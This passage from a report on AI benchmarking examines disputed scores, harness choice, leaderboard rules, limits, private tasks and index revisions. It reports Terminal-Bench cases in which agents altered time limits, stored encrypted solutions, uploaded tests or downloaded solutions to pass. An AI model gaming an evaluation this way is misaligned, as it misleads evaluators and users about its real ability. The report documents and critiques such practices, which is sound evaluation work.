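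Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, were more suspicious. Forlini quotes them on "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also criticised the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination test. The card doesn't even include the number of test items.

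Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. The model version, the time and compute it gets, the harness and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch, so the scores change too. Chen would like companies that revise a score to report what they changed about the test.

Both accounts could be true. Chen explains why a company ends up with several defensible numbers, and Reuel and Hardy worry about which one it publishes. If a team always chooses the higher number, the published scores will be too high even if every revision has an innocent cause, just as the best of ten equal harnesses scores 58%.

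The edits are weak evidence of such a preference. Several made Astra look better on launch day, but OpenAI reversed the large ones. The revisions that lasted added 0.2 points to Astra's coding score and 1.5 and 1.9 points to the scores of two Anthropic models. The complaint about documentation is stronger, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published material why a hallucination rate halved and then doubled.

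### Five questions for a disputed score

The cases above suggest five things to ask:

1. Did the system get information about the right answers that it wouldn't have in real use?
2. Had the model, or the people who built the harness, already met these tasks or close copies of them?
3. How many versions, settings and runs did the developer try, and how did it choose the one it reported?
4. Did the grader check the work itself, and did it do so in every run?
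5. Did the systems under comparison have the same harness, budget and limits?

A bad answer usually rules out one claim but not others. For example, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues judge that τ-bench's grader is sound but its harness is an uncontrolled influence. By their rules, a τ-bench score supports a claim about a model and harness together, but not about the model alone.

Sol's score on the recent version of ExploitBench is a hard case, because OpenAI has published two figures and has a reason to doubt each. The test contains 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and a model has to turn each one into a working attack. Astra scored 39.0%, which is about seven times Sol's lower figure of 5.5% and a little over three times its higher figure of 11.5%.

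The first two questions raise little concern. A real attacker, like the model, could see whether an attack had worked, and OpenAI chose vulnerabilities from the previous three months because models might have learned about older ones in training. On the third question, OpenAI reports the best result at any effort level but not the number of runs. If each of the 20 tasks is simply passed or failed, a single run would score a multiple of 5%. None of the three scores is a multiple of 5%, so there must have been several runs. The grading looks sound, although OpenAI warns that some of the attacks may be impossible, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%.

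In a footnote to the later version, OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit in the benchmark", which customers would not face, and adds that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Yet the company had told Fortune that it might withdraw the 11.5% because it reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. So neither figure clearly describes Sol as customers use it. Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol on this test, so a cap on turns probably hurt Sol more.

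This doesn't look like gaming, because the footnote discloses both numbers and the edit to 11.5% had made Astra's lead smaller. Astra's lead is still clear, at roughly eight successful attacks per run against one or two. But "seven times as good" is wrong, and a reader could easily conclude it from the table without the footnote. OpenAI could settle the ratio by running both models without the turn limit at settings that customers can buy. It did something similar on ExploitGym, a related test, where it lifted the six-hour time limit for both models and Astra led by 42.4% to 30.3%.

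## How have benchmark designers changed their tests and rules?

Designers have responded mainly by controlling test conditions more closely. They run every model in one simple harness, list whole systems separately, limit time and spending, hide some of the tasks, or penalize each action. Each rule has a drawback, and designers rewrote several in 2026 as models became too capable for them.

### One harness for every model

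ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without an agent harness. It allows tools only if a model's published settings list them, and it bans web search because a query could leak a hidden task onto the internet. It publishes its testing code and the models' answers to the public tasks so outsiders can check how it ran a test. But without tools, a model can't run a program to check its rule against the demonstrations, as Imbue's harness and similar ones relied on doing.

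Coding benchmarks need a harness because the model has to open files and run commands. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard uses a very small one, mini-SWE-agent, in which the model runs one command at a time, reads the result and has no other tools. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new run of current models because companies had not reported these scores themselves. He also noted that the official leaderboard is rarely updated, a common problem when one team has to run every test.

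Other testers have adopted the same harness. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses it for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Scale Labs, part of the data company that made SWE-Bench Pro, says that test started with a different harness, SWE-Agent. The software vendor Morph reports that by September 2026 the top three rows on the test's public board came from mini-SWE-agent, so a board with a "standard" harness can end up with results from two.

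### When a common harness handicaps a model

With a fixed harness, nobody can win by writing better software around the model, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models. But developers train their models to work in particular harnesses, and a common one may suit some models better than others. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in the shared Terminus-2 harness and in OpenAI's own Codex:

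| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The full model leads nano by 13 points with Terminus-2 but by less than 3 with Codex. Someone choosing between them on the Terminus-2 scores might pay for a much larger model and see little of that advantage in Codex, the harness OpenAI's customers are likely to use.

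The table doesn't show why the smaller models gained so much. They may have learned behaviors that suit Codex, or Codex may be the better harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues suggest one reason Codex might be better. In their records, Terminus-2 takes an agent straight from planning to execution to completion, while Codex and Claude Code let it keep checking and correcting its work. A shared harness therefore also determines how much every model can iterate, and a model that is good at correcting itself may have little chance to do so.

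Letting teams choose their own harness allows them to show the best their systems can do, but their scores then also reflect months of engineering. A team with a weaker model may win because it has better programmers. That result is fair for a customer buying the whole system, but it is a poor guide to which model reasons better.

The choice of harness doesn't always matter much. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch AI's own harness, for a total of eight different problems across the two runs. With so few successes, this is only weak evidence that the harnesses were equally good.

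Testers can run both kinds of harness instead of choosing one, as ARC Prize now does with its two labelled harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. This is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, six with each harness, cost about $358,500 in total at list prices.

### Separate boards for models and systems

SWE-bench has a Bash Only leaderboard and a full leaderboard, which accepts almost any system, including ones that make several attempts and review them. Terminal-Bench has one leaderboard with a separate row for each combination of agent and model, as Snorkel AI describes. Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* recommends the benchmark's own Terminus harness for testing a model rather than an agent. To compare two models fairly, a reader has to find rows where both ran with the same agent, and such rows may not exist.

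For Humanity's Last Exam, the main division is between models with and without tools. The official leaderboard, run by Scale Labs, leaves tools out, so Zoom created the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Zoom warns that copies of the questions on the web may inflate scores obtained with tools. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the designers tried to limit the benefit of searching in 2025. They looked for questions that models answered correctly only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers a person could easily find online. They used models such as GPT-4o, so current agents can probably find answers that the filter missed.

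Separate leaderboards also report different scores for the same benchmark. The highest score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.3% in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 text questions, while Scale Labs uses all 2,500, including those with images. The two leaderboards also may not have tested the same models.

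ARC Prize separates verified results from those on its community board. It began certifying scores because developers who reported their own results used different tasks and prompts, which made the scores hard to compare. Community entries must be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize reviews them only lightly. Except for a few older results on the semi-private grid puzzles, developers report these community scores themselves, using public tasks.

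An exceptional open-source entry can move from the community board to the verified one. Its developers must supply a notebook that ARC Prize can run with one click in under 12 hours, for no more than $10,000. ARC Prize then tests the entry on hidden tasks. It rarely does this, so most community scores stay unchecked. The community board's table also usually doesn't name the model. On ARC-AGI-3, DreamTeam scored 38.1% for $18,000 in May and Retrodict scored 99.9% for $654 in July, but readers can't tell from the table how much of that improvement came from a newer model.

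Letting developers bring their own harness also gives them more ways to break the rules. Terminal-Bench lists several cases. An agent from OpenBlock altered the time limits, and the company said it hadn't known this was forbidden. OpenBlock later stored encrypted solutions inside the agent, for which it apologised. QuantFlow's agent uploaded the tests for each task, which the company said was an accident. ForgeCode's agent sometimes downloaded a solution from the internet and copied it into its own instructions. Terminal-Bench now requires a full log of every successful attempt and uses another agent to check the logs for cheating.

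### Limits on time, money and attempts

Two testers can run the same benchmark with quite different limits. The table includes rules from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* and from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* and *SWE-bench Verified*. Cached tokens are text that the provider processed on an earlier turn.

| Test | Limit |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Two attempts per test input; $10,000 per run |
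| SWE-bench Verified, run by Epoch AI | 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached ones, after which the model submits its work as it stands |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 250 turns, with no limit on cost |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 8 hours per task |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, run by Artificial Analysis | 8 hours and 500 steps per task |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 1 million tokens, with a forced answer from 660,000 |
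| Humanity's Last Exam | One answer per question |

Changing a benchmark's turn or cost limits can make old and new scores incomparable. Older entries on SWE-Bench Pro's leaderboard had a cost limit and a 50-turn limit, according to the software vendor Verdent. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first published results and 36.3% in a later list with 250 turns and no cost limit. Its reasoning setting may also have changed, so the looser limits may not explain the whole 13-point increase.

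Terminal-Bench (2025) required all entrants to keep to its time limits, which then varied from task to task. Version 4.0, released in August 2026, gave every task the same eight-hour limit. The team had run the tasks with far more time and computing power than they needed, then looked for a setting that didn't affect the results. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, so the limit mostly stops runs that are making no progress. Hardware also matters. When Anthropic ran an earlier version on Google's cloud service, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the setup, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

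Generous limits also let models waste tokens, which a success rate alone doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its Terminal-Bench 4.0 run, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes ran out of time.

Epoch AI has loosened the token limit for its hardest math problems. On FrontierMath's ordinary problems, a conversation ends at 1 million tokens. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a budget of 1 million output tokens per attempt, with compaction when the conversation gets too long. Models also get web search and four attempts at each problem. The extra attempts cost money but don't make a success less convincing, because no answer key exists that could leak and a mathematician confirms any solution before Epoch AI counts it.

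ARC Prize runs each test only once. This saves money and sends the hidden tasks to outside servers less often, but it doesn't measure how much luck affects the score. For a model that solves 60% of 120 tasks on average, the standard deviation between runs could be as much as 4.5 percentage points. To account for luck, Scale Labs ranks one model above another on Humanity's Last Exam only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

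ARC Prize calculates costs from public list prices, even if a provider has donated the computation. This applies the same rule to all models and shows what a customer would pay, but a provider that sells below cost will look more efficient than it is.

ARC Prize's spending limit conflicts with its own results. The policy makes no exception to its $10,000 maximum for ARC-AGI-3, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. The note was there in June 2026, and ARC Prize kept it when it updated the page to describe the two harnesses it had used for Astra. The policy still contained the limit in November.

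ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy in the policy or in its post about Astra. Perhaps the limit applies to what ARC Prize itself pays, since it accepts free credits from providers but reports list prices. Or it may have made an exception without updating the wording. If it had enforced the limit at list prices, neither the 62.7% nor the 99.9% would have appeared.

### Private tasks

ARC Prize requires the companies that receive its semi-private tasks during testing to agree not to keep the data. It accepts that some tasks may still leak over time and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. The fully private tasks are safer because contest entries run on them offline, but Chollet and colleagues point out that this excludes models available only over the internet.

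ARC Prize compares a community entry's results on public and semi-private tasks before accepting its score. The two scores must be within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's replay harness, which scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, would need at least 85% on the semi-private games, where it has no moves to replay.

The rule is much weaker at low scores. An agent with 13% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games could score zero on the hidden ones and still be within 15 points. The 3-point rule for ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, is too strict. Suppose a system would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run, and ARC Prize tests it on two random sets of 120. The two scores would differ by more than 3 points well over half the time by chance. ARC Prize has matched its actual sets for difficulty, which should reduce the difference, but an honest entry could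 still fail.

Public results can also mislead developers. Faisal reports that a prizewinner in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict results on the contest's leaderboard.

Some AI developers may have seen a benchmark's private questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI uses for testing, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Scale Labs has a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones, but it doesn't publish the results. In September 2026, CAIS released an updated version of the exam that replaced some easy public questions with harder ones from the private set. This kept the exam difficult, but the questions moved to the public set can no longer help detect overfitting.

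Outsiders have to take more on trust when they can't see the tasks. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests, and five of them sponsored ARC-AGI-3's development. It promises that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over results, and it requires staff with an interest in a company to stay out of decisions about that company's models. Three outside academics review its methods, but not each result.

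### Harder tasks and new versions

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had put off changes to keep the index stable during model launches. But models were improving so quickly that it released version 4.2 on 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that no longer separated the best models.

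One of the two new tests, AA-Briefcase, uses private tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks and include thousands of files. The other, GDP.pdf, asks questions about long professional documents, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. The share of the index based on private material doubled to 40%. Later that month, Artificial Analysis raised that share to 45% in version 4.3 by adding 657 private office tasks. It also switched to the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0.

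The 45% includes tests where only the answers are private, such as CritPt, a set of physics problems that makes up 10% of the index. Hiding the answers prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still use the questions to prepare their models.

When an index is revised, its new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra in version 4.2, but the two tied at 53 in version 4.3, although neither model had changed. In October, version 5.0 replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of its questions and CritPt with a harder version. Artificial Analysis made CritPt harder by leaving out the 30 problems that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. Removing solved problems leaves more room for the best models' scores to differ, but it lowers every model's score.

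Terminal-Bench uses its version numbers to show which old scores are still valid. A change in the first part means that testers must run the agents again, for example because the tasks or time limits have changed. A change in the second part means that they only need to regrade saved work, and a change in the third means that the old scores stand. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Such repairs matter because some failures are caused by faults in the benchmark. Lin and colleagues' reviewers examined the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. A task from SWE-Bench Pro, for example, checked for exact wording that its instructions never mentioned, so an agent could not reliably solve it however many honest attempts it made.

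### Charging for actions and mistakes

ARC-AGI-3 counts each move against the score, so it required an expensive human baseline. ARC Prize paid its 458 testers $115 per session, or more than $52,000 in total before bonuses.

Other tests penalize wrong answers instead. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts points for false answers but not for declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

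In AutomationBench-AA, the set of office tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, an agent gets partial credit for each objective it achieves, but no credit for the task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Astra's average score was 68.5%, but it achieved every objective without such a mistake on only 41.6% of tasks. The grader checks only the final state of the simulated software, so an agent that damages a record and repairs it before finishing loses no credit. In ARC-AGI-3, both the mistake and the repair would count as moves.
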